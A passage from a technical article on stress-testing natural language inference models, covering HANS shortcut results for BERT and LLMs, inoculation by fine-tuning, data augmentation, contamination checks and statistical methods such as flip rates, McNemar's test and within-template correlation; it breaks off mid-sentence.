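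These models have different biases. Llama 2 13B answered "entailment" to nearly everything in the last two columns, much as BERT had done. Mistral 7B tended towards the opposite error, rejecting about half of the hypotheses that did follow. GPT-4 never accepted a false hypothesis that rearranged the premise's words, but it accepted about a quarter of the false hypotheses that were subsequences of the premise. Its average over the six scores is 90%, between the crowdworkers' 76% and the linguists' 97%.

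Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on non-entailed constituents from 80.0% to 94.0% but lowered it on non-entailed subsequences from 73.5% to 61.3%. Written reasoning can repeat the mistake. For example, given a premise in which the manager near the professor recommended the bankers, Gemini-Pro explained that the hypothesis that the professor recommended them "simply restates the same idea".

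Adding worked examples to the prompt sometimes made performance much worse. After Yuan and colleagues added three MNLI examples, Llama 2 70B scored almost 100% on entailment and under 4% on non-entailment in all three parts. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs barely changed, so a tester who looked only at MNLI would have missed the problem.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that, without step-by-step reasoning, larger models rely on shortcuts more than smaller ones do. The Llama 2 results on non-entailed examples fit that conclusion when the prompt contains worked examples, with average accuracy falling from 56% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 24% for the 13-billion one and 3% for the largest. Without worked examples, the averages are 37%, 16% and 43%, which show no trend, and GPT-4 did best of all.

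Newer papers rarely report separate scores for each label. Min and colleagues' 82% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could mean anything from 64% to 100% on the non-entailed half. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for the small model Gemma 3 1B, which is close to chance. Nobody appears to have published separate entailment and non-entailment scores for the leading models of late 2026. Given how well GPT-4 did, it would be surprising if they still failed the way BERT did, but the subsequence examples are worth checking.

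### Have models seen the test?

HANS and the code that generates it have been freely available online since 2019, so a recent model might score highly because it was trained on HANS or similar examples. Little such training would be needed, since BERT's score on every part of HANS rose to 100% when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the same templates to its training data.

Madaan and colleagues looked for test examples in the data they had used to train two Llama-style models. They marked a test example as suspect if it contained sequences of eight tokens that also occurred in the training data. They found almost no suspect examples in HANS.

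This is reassuring about those two models, but the method isn't well suited to HANS. A sentence like "The senators mentioned the artist" has fewer than eight tokens, so a match would have to extend into the hypothesis, which could happen only if the training data had the two sentences side by side in the same layout. The method would also miss new examples made from HANS's templates, and training on such examples was enough for BERT to do well on HANS. And it can't be applied to commercial models whose training data is secret.

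A model that had learned the templates should do well on all of them, as BERT did after its extra training. GPT-4's 73.5% on non-entailed subsequences and GPT-4o's 82% overall suggest that neither model had memorised the answers, though either could have seen part of the set.

A more direct check is to write new pairs with full overlap, using different words and constructions, and compare the scores with those on HANS. McCoy and colleagues did this on a small scale with an existing set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. BERT, trained only on MNLI, got every entailed pair right but just over a quarter of the non-entailed pairs. If a current model did well on HANS but poorly on new pairs like these, it would probably have learned patterns specific to HANS.

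## What causes a failure: training data, model or test

Suppose a model is given the premise "Ana, but not Ben, is a baker" and predicts that Ben is a baker. Its training data may have had so few sentences with "but not" that it never had to learn what they mean. Or the model may be unable to learn this, whatever its training data. DAM, for example, ignores word order, so it can't distinguish this premise from "Ben, but not Ana, is a baker". If neither explanation holds, the test itself may be faulty.

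The remedy for a failure is more varied training data, a different model or a corrected test, depending on the cause. A failure rate doesn't show which remedy is needed, and more than one cause may apply.

### Faults in the test

The simplest fault in a test is a wrong label. One of CheckList's tests for the Quora task labelled "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as the same question, so a model that correctly told them apart failed the test. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) noticed the error and reversed the label in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*.

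Other tests mix two abilities. A model that misjudges whether the premise "The train left at 9:40, not at 9:15" entails the hypothesis "The train left after half past nine" may have misread the "not" or may be bad at comparing times. Removing "not at 9:15" from the premise leaves a pair that tests only the comparison, so a tester can separate the two causes by running both versions.

HANS has a similar problem, because some of its sentences are hard to read. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" answered that Jerry had played the violin. Crowdworkers also scored lower on HANS (76%) than workers from the same website had scored on MNLI in an earlier study (92%). Some of a model's errors on such sentences may therefore come from difficulty with the grammar rather than from a shortcut.

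Having people label a sample will catch most wrong and ambiguous labels, but it won't show whether a model can pass the test by using some regularity in the examples, because people may never notice that regularity.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed an experiment to separate the causes. They take a model trained on the original dataset and score it on both the original benchmark and the new test. Then they train it further on at most 1,000 examples from the new test and score it again on held-back examples from both. The name comes from vaccination, since the model gets a small dose of what made it fail.

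| Score on the new test | Score on the original benchmark | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| rises to about the benchmark score | stays high | The original training data lacked such cases. |
| stays low | stays the same | The model can't adapt to these cases. |
| rises or stays low | falls | The test examples conflict with the original data. |

The reasoning behind the first row is that a model can hardly learn a difficult new ability from a hundred examples, so if a hundred are enough, the model probably already had most of what it needed.

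The other two rows are less certain. If a test's labels were wrong at random, training would not help, and the result would look like a weakness of the model. Consistently wrong labels would teach the model a false rule and could lower its score on the original benchmark. So it makes sense to check the labels before running the experiment.

Liu and colleagues also chose the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, using scores on the new test. This slightly exaggerates the improvements but strengthens the results where nothing improved.

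### Which stress tests fell where

Liu and colleagues applied the method to the 2018 stress tests with two models trained on MNLI, ESIM and DAM.

| Stress test | Result | Details |
|---|---|---|
| "and true is true" | gap closed | 100 examples closed over 90% of ESIM's gap. |
| "and false is not true" | gap closed | 100 examples closed over 90% of ESIM's gap. |
| Typing errors | no real change | A version of ESIM that also reads individual letters did no better. |
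| Long premise | no real change | ESIM's score was only 2.5% below its original score to begin with. |
| Quantities | gap closed, MNLI score fell | ESIM needed 100 examples and DAM 750. |

They left out the antonym test because all its examples are contradictions. A model trained on it would simply learn to answer "contradiction".

The results for the two added clauses suggest that MNLI was the problem, because it has no hypotheses that end in this way. But a model could close the gap by learning to ignore the last few words of the hypothesis, without learning anything about statements that are always true. Similarly, reading comprehension models trained on passages with a distracting last sentence learned to skip it.

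The test on quantities is the most interesting, because it turned out to be faulty. It seemed unlikely that ESIM had learned arithmetic from 100 examples, so Liu and colleagues looked for an easier way to pass. They found three rules, applied in order, that use only the phrases "more than" and "less than":

| Rule | Examples it applies to | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence has either phrase, answer "contradiction". | 1,235 | 1,235 |
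| If the hypothesis has one, answer "neutral". | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| If only the premise has one, answer "entailment". | 3,697 | 2,466 |

Together the rules get 82% of the 7,596 examples right without comparing any numbers, so a high score on this test after training is no evidence of numerical reasoning. The rules would be useless on MNLI, which may be why both models got worse there. An inability to compare numbers is still a plausible explanation for the low scores before training.

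Later work found the same conflict in a related task, where the premise is a table of facts. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes training RoBERTa-large on 100 to 300 altered examples. The model improved on altered examples but got worse on the original test sets.

### Adding HANS-like examples to training

HANS makes it unusually easy to tell a data problem from a model problem. The 30,000 HANS-like examples that brought BERT to a perfect score equal about 8% of MNLI's size. McCoy and colleagues also trained their other three models with them. ESIM too got every part of HANS right, and both models' MNLI scores rose by 0.3 points. Both models could evidently represent the distinctions, but training on MNLI alone hadn't taught them to.

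DAM was trained on the same examples but still scored only 26% on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, and its MNLI score fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. Given a passive premise such as "The doctor was paid by the actor", no amount of training can make it give different answers for "The actor paid the doctor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

BERT's perfect score could still mean that it had memorised the templates. To find out, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, each time leaving a different six of the 30 templates out of the training data and testing the model on those six. Some of BERT's results were:

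| Premise and hypothesis | Correct label | MNLI only | MNLI plus other HANS templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. / The artists saw the authors. | non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
| Certainly the lawyers advised the manager. / The lawyers advised the manager. | entailment | 100% | 96% |
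| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. / The senators ran. | non-entailment | 50% | 100% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. / The banker ran. | entailment | 100% | 3% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. / The tourists supported the authors. | entailment | 100% | 0% |

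BERT's results for "probably" and "certainly" are impressive because it correctly treated the two words differently without having seen either template in training. With "unless" and "because", it mostly predicted that the sentence did not entail its first clause, which is correct for "unless" but wrong for "because".

The results on passive sentences show that BERT learned a bad rule whichever kind it was trained on. When the training data had only entailed passives, it accepted all the non-entailed ones, and when the data had only non-entailed passives, it rejected all the entailed ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that in the second case BERT had learned to treat every passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

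Across all 30 templates, BERT's average accuracy on left-out non-entailed examples rose from 12% to 56%, but its average accuracy on left-out entailed examples fell from 98% to 73%. Average accuracy across the two labels rose only from 55% to 64%. The training taught BERT something that carried over to new templates, but a good part of the apparent gain came from answering "entailment" less often.

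McCoy and colleagues also tested the fully trained BERT on the outside set of animal comparisons. Its accuracy on short non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73%, with no loss on the entailed ones. On long pairs it rose only from 26% to 33%. They suspect sentence length is the reason, since most HANS sentences are short.

### Swapping subjects and objects

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tried much smaller additions to the training data, without using HANS, to decide between two explanations of BERT's failure. If BERT already represented the grammar but hadn't learned from MNLI to use it for inference (a "missed connection"), a few examples of one construction should help with many others. If BERT didn't represent the grammar, it would need many examples of each construction, and training on one wouldn't help with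 the rest.

One data augmentation method swaps the subject and object of hypotheses from MNLI. The original sentence, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", is the premise, the swapped version, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", is the hypothesis, and the pair is labelled neutral. Some of the swapped sentences are odd, and some labels are wrong. For example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer too. Still, BERT's MNLI accuracy stayed at 84% when as many as 1,215 of these pairs were added to its training data.

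With the largest set, the HANS results changed as follows:

| Part of HANS | Non-entailment | Entailment | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 28% → 73% | 96% → 77% | 62% → 75% |
| Subsequence | 5% → 23% | 99% → 85% | 52% → 54% |
| Constituent | 13% → 18% | 99% → 97% | 56% → 58% |

The improvement on lexical overlap extended well beyond swapped subjects and objects. For premises like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" with the hypothesis "The doctors saw the manager", accuracy rose from 41% to 89%. On non-entailed pairs with relative clauses, it rose from 33% to 83%. A set of 405 swapped pairs worked almost as well as the largest set, but randomly shuffling the words of MNLI sentences didn't help. These results are good evidence for a missed connection on these constructions.

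BERT's accuracy on the other two parts of HANS barely improved once losses on entailed pairs were counted. Its overall accuracy on passives fell, because accuracy rose from 1% to 13% on non-entailed passives but dropped from 100% to 67% on entailed ones. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT may not have learned enough about passives in pretraining.

The BERT in the 2019 experiment could still learn passives, and got them all right when given about a thousand HANS-like examples of each kind. So when a tester concludes that a model can't do something, the model often needs more examples than the tester has tried. By contrast, no number of examples would fix DAM's problem with passives.

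### Does training on a suite teach the ability?

A model trained on a suite may have learned patterns specific to the suite instead of the ability the suite is supposed to test. One way to check is to test the model on the HANS templates left out of training. The most thorough checks come from two studies outside NLI that use BERT.

In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT on cases from a test suite for hate speech detection. The suite has 3,728 cases in 29 tests, which are grouped into 11 classes, such as negation and the use of slurs. When they left one test out of the training data, BERT still improved on it. But when they left out a whole class, BERT did not improve on that class, and its score on real tweets fell significantly. BERT seems to have learned from closely related tests, and perhaps from the suite's style of writing.

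Their 2023 study used the CheckList suites for sentiment analysis, Quora question pairs and reading comprehension. The scores below are for BERT models trained on a mixture of ordinary and suite examples. Each score is the harmonic mean of the average pass rate on the suite and the score on ordinary examples, so it is high only if both are high.

| Task | No suite training | Trained on all tests | One test left out | A class left out | A test type left out |
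|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 80.1 | 71.8 |
| Quora pairs | 74.7 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 72.6 | 75.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 91.4 | 66.5 | 64.4 | 63.1 |

In the fourth and fifth columns, the score for each test comes from a model that didn't train on that test or class. In the last column, it comes from a model that didn't train on that type of test (minimum functionality, invariance or directional).

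The sentiment model learned something that carried over to new tests and even to new classes. The Quora model learned much less of general use, and the reading model learned nothing that helped with new tests. The second column of scores doesn't show these differences, because all three models appear to have become excellent there.

When Luz de Araujo and Roth finished by training the reading model on suite examples without mixing in ordinary ones, its share of exactly correct answers on ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Judging by the combined score, it still passed about 90% of the suite. A test suite can therefore be almost useless for measuring ability once a model has trained on it.

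The LoNLI results for NLI fit the same pattern, since RoBERTa-large did far better on the capabilities it had trained on than on those left out of its training. The fairest test of a fix is a suite written by other people with other sentences, as with the comparisons of nasty animals.

### Using the same data differently

MNLI already has some pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut, and giving them more weight in training is an alternative to adding more examples. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this in August 2026 with UNMASK, which finds possible shortcuts automatically and checks whether a model uses them.

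UNMASK has a language model propose surface patterns, each written as a small piece of code that returns true or false. It keeps the patterns that correlate with a particular label in MNLI. A language model then removes the pattern from some sentence pairs without changing the correct label, and UNMASK measures how much the tested model's probabilities change.

This second step matters because models don't always rely on the shortcuts in their training data. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on MNLI. Neither clearly relied on the strongest pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, but that pattern had only 27 edited pairs, too few to rule out a small effect. A reviewer also checked 50 of the NLI edits and judged that 45 had kept their label. Some of the others had softened the original, for example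 by changing "never" to "rarely".

To reduce the reliance on shortcuts, one of the methods in the study pairs BERT with a simple model that sees only the patterns. During training, BERT gains little from examples that the simple model already gets right, so it has to learn more from the rest. These are the averages of three training runs:

| | Standard BERT | BERT with the method |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.6% | 83.7% |
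| HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap | 9.5% | 54.3% |
| HANS, non-entailed subsequence | 1.4% | 15.3% |
| HANS, non-entailed constituent | 5.3% | 29.0% |
| HANS overall | 52.4% | 63.8% |

The overall scores imply that accuracy on entailed pairs fell from about 99% to 95%, so this isn't mainly a switch towards predicting "non-entailment". But the 54.3% is an average of three runs that scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%, and with that much variation they give only a rough idea of how well the method works.

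The result suggests that the shortage of counterexamples in MNLI does not fully explain the failure. BERT learned much more from the few it has when the training method stopped rewarding the shortcut. A better model can also manage with the same data, as standard RoBERTa scored 80.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in the same study. Whether a dataset has enough counterexamples therefore depends on the model and the training method.

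### Synthetic training data

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, which may strengthen old shortcuts. Zhang and Pavlick tested this in February 2025 with Llama 2 7B. They trained one copy to write MNLI-like pairs and another to label pairs. Then they trained the labelling model further on between about 18,000 and 73,000 of the synthetic pairs and tested it on MNLI and HANS. They repeated this with labelling models that had first been trained on anything from none to all of MNLI.

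They expected the MNLI score to rise and the HANS score to fall. This pattern was clear only when the labelling model had started with 20,000 MNLI examples. The model that had started with all of MNLI also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily as the synthetic data increased. Real MNLI pairs usually helped more than synthetic ones, or did less harm.

The effect may have been weak because the overlap shortcut, though it applied more often in the synthetic data than in MNLI, was hardly more reliable. About 3.9% of entailed hypotheses in the synthetic data had full overlap with the premise, compared with 1.6% in MNLI, but full overlap was also more common among the other pairs. Of all the pairs with full overlap, 92% were entailed in the synthetic data and 90% in MNLI. Zhang and Pavlick's extreme dataset, in which overlap always meant entailment, did severely reduce accuracy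 on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs, so the method could have detected a strong effect.

This result comes from one small 2023 model that generated data for another copy of itself, and Zhang and Pavlick didn't filter the pairs for quality. Results might differ for other shortcuts, such as negation.

### What changes with prompted models

With a fine-tuned model, a researcher can count how many MNLI pairs contradict a shortcut. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can count such examples in the training data. These models were also trained on so much text that it is very unlikely to have contained no sentences with "but not", for example. More likely, the model hasn't connected what it learned from the text with the question in the prompt, much as BERT hadn't connected grammar with inference.

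A wrong answer to one prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested. InstructGPT, for example, did poorly on ScoNe's direct questions but well when the same reasoning came up in a story. If another reasonable prompt consistently produces the right answer, the original wording was at least part of the problem.

Failures can also come from unclear label definitions. Some pairs are neutral in strict logic but contradictory if both sentences describe the same event, as MNLI's annotators might assume. A fine-tuned model can learn that convention from thousands of examples, but a prompted model has only its instructions, which don't state the convention if they just list the three labels.

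The format of the answer can also cause a failure. If a scoring program accepts only a single word, it may count "This is probably neutral" as an error even when neutral is right. Testers should count unreadable answers separately from wrong labels.

Putting a few worked examples from the suite in the prompt is the closest equivalent to inoculation. If the score jumps after two or three examples, the model had probably misunderstood the question or the format. But it could also have learned a rule from the examples, like the ones that solve the quantities test, so the examples should use different templates from the test items.

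Scores on the original benchmark are still needed, though they can fail to show a problem that the prompt causes. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, worked examples in the prompt pushed Llama 2 70B towards answering "entailment" on HANS but hardly changed its accuracy on MNLI.

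## Comparing models on the same suite

Two models can lose the same amount of accuracy on a test and behave differently. Suppose a tester makes a label-preserving change to 1,000 pairs from a suite with two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and two models both score 90% on the original pairs and 88% on the changed ones. One model changes its answer on 20 pairs, each time from right to wrong. The other changes its answer on 200 pairs, 110 from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right.

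| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 880 | 790 |
| Right, then wrong | 20 | 110 |
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 90 |
| Wrong both times | 100 | 10 |
| Accuracy on changed pairs | 88% | 88% |
| Fall in accuracy | 2 points | 2 points |
| Flip rate | 2% | 20% |
| Failure rate among originally correct pairs | 2.2% | 12.2% |

### What each measure counts

Accuracy on the changed pairs measures how well a model handles the new wording, but not how many errors the change caused. The steady model and the erratic model each got 120 changed pairs wrong. The steady model had already got 100 of its 120 wrong in their original form, while the erratic model had got only 10 wrong.

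The fall in accuracy is new errors minus corrections. The flip rate counts both and, with three labels, also includes changes from one wrong label to the other. Verma and colleagues chose the flip rate as their main measure because a robust model should give a paraphrased pair the same answer even if that answer is wrong. In a directional test, however, a flip is usually the desired result.

The failure rate among originally correct pairs measures how often a change makes the model lose a right answer, and leaves out wrong answers that become right. It can be much larger than the fall in accuracy. *PROOF* (2026) tested 18 language models on multiple-choice questions about facts, with several wordings of each question. With the worst wording, Mistral NeMo failed on 79% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, but its accuracy never fell by more than 33 points. The failure rate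 alone doesn't show what went wrong, because many of the failures across the 18 models were refusals to choose, or wrong answers other than the one a misleading hint had suggested.

With two labels, readers can calculate any of the four measures if the tester publishes the four counts at the top of the table.

### Different models, different tests

Failure rates among the pairs a model originally got right are hard to compare between models, because different models get different pairs right. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 pairs are easy and 400 are hard. A weak model gets only the easy pairs right, while a strong model gets the easy pairs and 300 of the hard ones right. After a change in wording, each model fails on 2% of the easy pairs it had got right, and the strong model also fails on 20% of the hard pairs it had got right. The strong model's overall failure rate is then 8% and the weak model's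 is 2%, although they do equally well on the easy pairs.

The weak model's failure rate is 12 out of 600, or 2%. The strong model fails on 12 easy pairs and 60 hard ones, which is 72 out of 900, or 8%. It looks four times as fragile, although it does just as well on the easy pairs and also gets 240 hard ones right. Arakelyan and colleagues' fooling rates have the same weakness.

Equal accuracy doesn't remove the problem. The steady and erratic models each got 900 original pairs right, but they may have as few as 800 of those in common. A tester can restrict the comparison to pairs that both models got right, but these will mostly be easy, so it makes sense to report the flip rate on all pairs as well.

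### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for matched data in 1947 that suits this situation. It ignores the pairs on which a model was right both times or wrong both times. If the change in wording had no overall effect on accuracy, each remaining pair would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like a coin toss. Let *b* be the number that went from right to wrong and *c* the number that went the other way. The test statistic is

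χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance.

For the steady model, this gives (20 − 0)² / 20 = 20. The chance of 20 coin tosses all landing the same way is about one in 500,000, so the two-point fall in accuracy is almost certainly real. The erratic model's accuracy also fell by two points, but its result is only (110 − 90)² / 200 = 2. A result at least that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time, so it isn't convincing evidence of a real fall.

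This doesn't make the erratic model more robust. The test only compares the number of losses with the number of gains, so a model could flip on every pair and still pass. To compare flip rates, the tester instead counts the pairs on which only one of the two models flipped and applies the test to those counts. If the steady model's 20 flips are all on pairs where the erratic model also flipped, the counts are 180 and 0, and χ² is 180. If the models never flipped on the same pair, the counts are 200 and 20, and χ² is about 147. Either way, the difference in flip rates is far too large to attribute to chance.

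Matching the answers removes variation unrelated to the change. If the tester treated 90% and 88% as scores on two unrelated sets of pairs, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance variation) would be 1.4 points for both models, and neither fall would be clearly larger than chance. With matching, the standard error drops to 0.4 points for the steady model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same approach whenever two models answer the same questions, since models tend to do worse on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled comparisons of this kind can detect differences several times smaller.

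Matching doesn't help for the erratic model. It got 88% of the changed pairs right when it had been right on the original and 90% when it had been wrong, so whether it got the original right barely predicts whether it will get the changed pair right. A model that makes errors at random would behave like this, and it might change its answer just as often if the tester asked the identical question twice.

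Testers of prompted models can check for random variation by running the original pairs twice, unchanged. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, warns that when a model samples its answers at random, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison of two samples from the same model for this reason. If 15% of answers change on a rerun, a 20% flip rate after rewording is much weaker evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

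Setting a model's temperature (which controls how random its answers are) to zero makes its answers more repeatable, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. A model that would answer "entailment" 55% of the time will then always answer "entailment", which can increase the variation in scores between questions. He recommends using the model's probability for the right label as the score where possible, or averaging several answers to each question.

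### Thousands of examples from a few templates

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If all 20 of the steady model's flips came from one template, they might have a single cause, and the one-in-500,000 figure would be meaningless.

The within-template correlation, ρ, measures how alike a model's results are on examples from the same template. It is 0 if the model has the same accuracy on every template, and 1 if it gets each template either all right or all wrong. With *N* examples in total and *m* from each template, the examples carry about as much information as

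N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 8 templates with 1,000 examples each and a correlation of 0.3, this is

8,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.3) = 8,000 / 300.7 ≈ 27.

More examples from the same templates barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 8 / 0.3, which is also about 27. Cutting each template to ten examples would still leave an effective sample size of about 22. Spreading 8,000 examples over 100 templates would raise it to about 324.

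Suppose a model scores 70% on the 8,000 examples. The margin of error is about 1 point either way if we treat the examples as independent, but about 17 points if we account for the fact that they come from only eight templates. Even 17 points is optimistic, because eight templates are too few to estimate reliably how much scores vary between templates.

BERT's average accuracies on HANS's 15 non-entailed templates, taken over many training runs, imply a correlation of about 0.2 between results on examples from the same template, so a correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. At 0.2, the 15,000 examples carry about as much information as 75 independent ones. If the correlation on LoNLI were 0.3, its 363,000 examples would be equivalent to about 1,200 independent ones.

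The loss of information matters only for conclusions that go beyond the templates in the suite, such as "this model is better at negation".

Ordinary benchmarks have a milder version of the problem. Miller calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and found that they tripled once he allowed for the shared passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, instead of single paraphrases. A tester can resample whole templates in the same way.

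With only a few templates, an even simpler check is to count the templates on which each model did better. If there are eight templates and the two models are equally good, the model the tester named in advance as the likely winner would win on all eight by chance less than 1% of the time, and on at least seven about 4% of the time. If the tester didn't name one, the chance that either model wins on at least seven is about 7%.

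### A hundred versions of BERT

Fine-tuned models have another source of variation, because training the same model twice doesn't produce the same result. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. These were the results:

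| Test | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| HANS, non-entailed subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| HANS, non-entailed constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% |
| Swapped subject and object | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Hypothesis drawn from a phrase like "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive premise | 0% | 4% | 1% |

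The last three rows are single templates from the non-entailed lexical overlap part. On MNLI, pairs of runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, and all 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples. A tester could not tell from those results that one run could reject most of the swapped sentences while another accepted them all.

The range also explains why other studies report different scores for BERT on non-entailed lexical overlap. Their scores of 9.5%, 16% and 28% all lie well inside it. The failure on passives, however, appeared in every run, so a single run would have been enough to find it.

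The standard deviation across runs on lexical overlap was 12 points, so the difference between two randomly chosen runs with the same model and data has a standard deviation of about 17 points. A 10-point gain from a training method in a single run may therefore be due to chance. Averaging five runs of each model reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 8 points.

An average over runs can also be misleading. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work on the same 100 models, which found that they fall into two groups. One group makes some use of grammar, while the other treats a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. After training, the two groups were in separate regions of weight space. An average score that falls between the groups might not match any actual model, so it is better to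 publish every run's result.

Choosing the run with the best benchmark score doesn't solve the problem. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 runs of BERT-base trained to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. The top 15% of runs on one set of held-out examples were only 0.09% better than average on another, so most of their lead on the first set was luck.

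Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model 100 times. They usually have one finished version, so their results describe that version and not what its design or training method would typically produce.

### Comparing fine-tuned and prompted models

A fine-tuned NLI model always returns one of its labels, but a prompted model may not answer the question. Several of the tester's choices can also favour one kind of model over the other.

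Models compared on the same suite should choose from the same labels. Otherwise, their scores can differ even when neither has any ability. Some suites merge neutral and contradiction into non-entailment. If a model guesses at random among all three labels and the tester then merges its answers, it gets 67% of the non-entailed pairs right and 33% of the entailed pairs. A model that guesses at random between entailment and non-entailment gets 50% of each.

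Merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label can also hide a weakness, because a model that calls neutral pairs contradictions is then marked correct. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that most models rarely answered "undetermined", the closest equivalent of "neutral", on logical inferences.

The wording of the question can change which model scores higher. Hasan and colleagues asked about the same inferences in five ways, each with a negated version. With "Is it valid to conclude that ...?" and its negation "Is it invalid ...?", Gemma 4 31B scored 100% and GPT-oss 120B scored 63%. With "Does it follow that ...?" and "Does it not follow that ...?", Gemma scored 50% and GPT-oss scored 53%. Much of the drop comes from the negated version, "Does it not follow that ...?"

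Changes in wording can alter model rankings outside NLI too. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested up to thirteen models on simple writing instructions, such as using an exact number of words. Under the most disruptive wording, 24.1% of the pairs of models that had differed in score swapped places, and a different model came first. A fair comparison uses several wordings for every model and reports the range of scores. A tester who picks the best wording for each model should choose it using examples outside the test.

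**Refusals and unreadable answers**

DeepSeek-R1 7B scored 20.2% in Hasan and colleagues' study, far below the 50% that guessing would give. The scoring program couldn't find a clear "yes" or "no" in 61.5% of the model's answers and counted those as errors. The model got about 52% of the rest right. The share of unreadable answers ranged from 46% with Indian names to 87% with Japanese names, which made the model's accuracy seem to depend on nationality much more than it did.

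Leaving out the unanswered questions would again mean scoring each model on a different test. Another option is to force an answer. Hasan and colleagues did this only for Qwen3 4B, which had failed to give a usable answer up to 96% of the time. Reporting accuracy both with and without the unanswered questions is clearest.

*Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) measured the effect of asking models to reason step by step on ContractNLI, an NLI dataset whose premises are contracts. The reasoning prompt raised a Nemotron model's accuracy by 43.8 points. Most of that gain is weak evidence of better inference, because Nemotron's direct answers had often been in a form the scoring program couldn't read, and the prompt fixed that. The prompt didn't help GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-A3B, which were already doing well, and it made Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B worse.

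In *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), the direct prompt only asks for "entailment" or "contradiction", while the reasoning prompt also explains what to look for and specifies how the last line must begin. If the reasoning prompt gets better results, any of these differences could be the reason. A fairer control would add the same explanation and answer format to the direct prompt.

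Reasoning can also help. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), which tests questions about deeply nested sentences, turning on a Claude model's reasoning raised its accuracy on the hardest questions from 18.0% to 58.8%. But reasoning models may also apply stricter logic than NLI annotators did. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* found that these models did much worse on inferences where formal logic and everyday judgement disagree. Non-reasoning models built on the same base often did better on those inferences when asked to explain their steps.

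Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, wherever they could. This makes the models more comparable with BERT, which also answers directly, but the results don't show how those models perform with reasoning on.

LoNLI is public, so a recent prompted model may have trained on it, while a model fine-tuned only on MNLI has not. Even a little exposure would make the comparison unreliable. Tarunesh and colleagues found that roughly ten examples per template were enough to bring an MNLI version of RoBERTa-large to about 100% on 13 of the 17 capabilities.

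### An average or a profile?

A single average makes models easy to compare, but it depends on how the tester weights the parts of the suite. Hasan and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy in five ways. With every answer counted equally, Gemma 4 12B scored 76.4% and ranked second among 29 models. With equal weight given to valid and invalid inferences, and to plain and negated questions, the same answers scored 67.9% and the model ranked seventh. A tester should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results.

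LoNLI counts a template as passed if a model's accuracy is above 80%, failed if it is below 20%, and "unsure" in between. These bands can separate models with the same average accuracy. A model that scores 50% on each of two templates is rated "unsure" on both, while one that scores 100% and 0% passes one and fails the other.

Tarunesh and colleagues found that DistilBERT was unsure about 52 of the first version's templates, nearly as many as BERT and far more than RoBERTa. RoBERTa was more consistent, but a consistent model can be consistently wrong. These are the results for templates that give two people's years of birth and ask who was born first:

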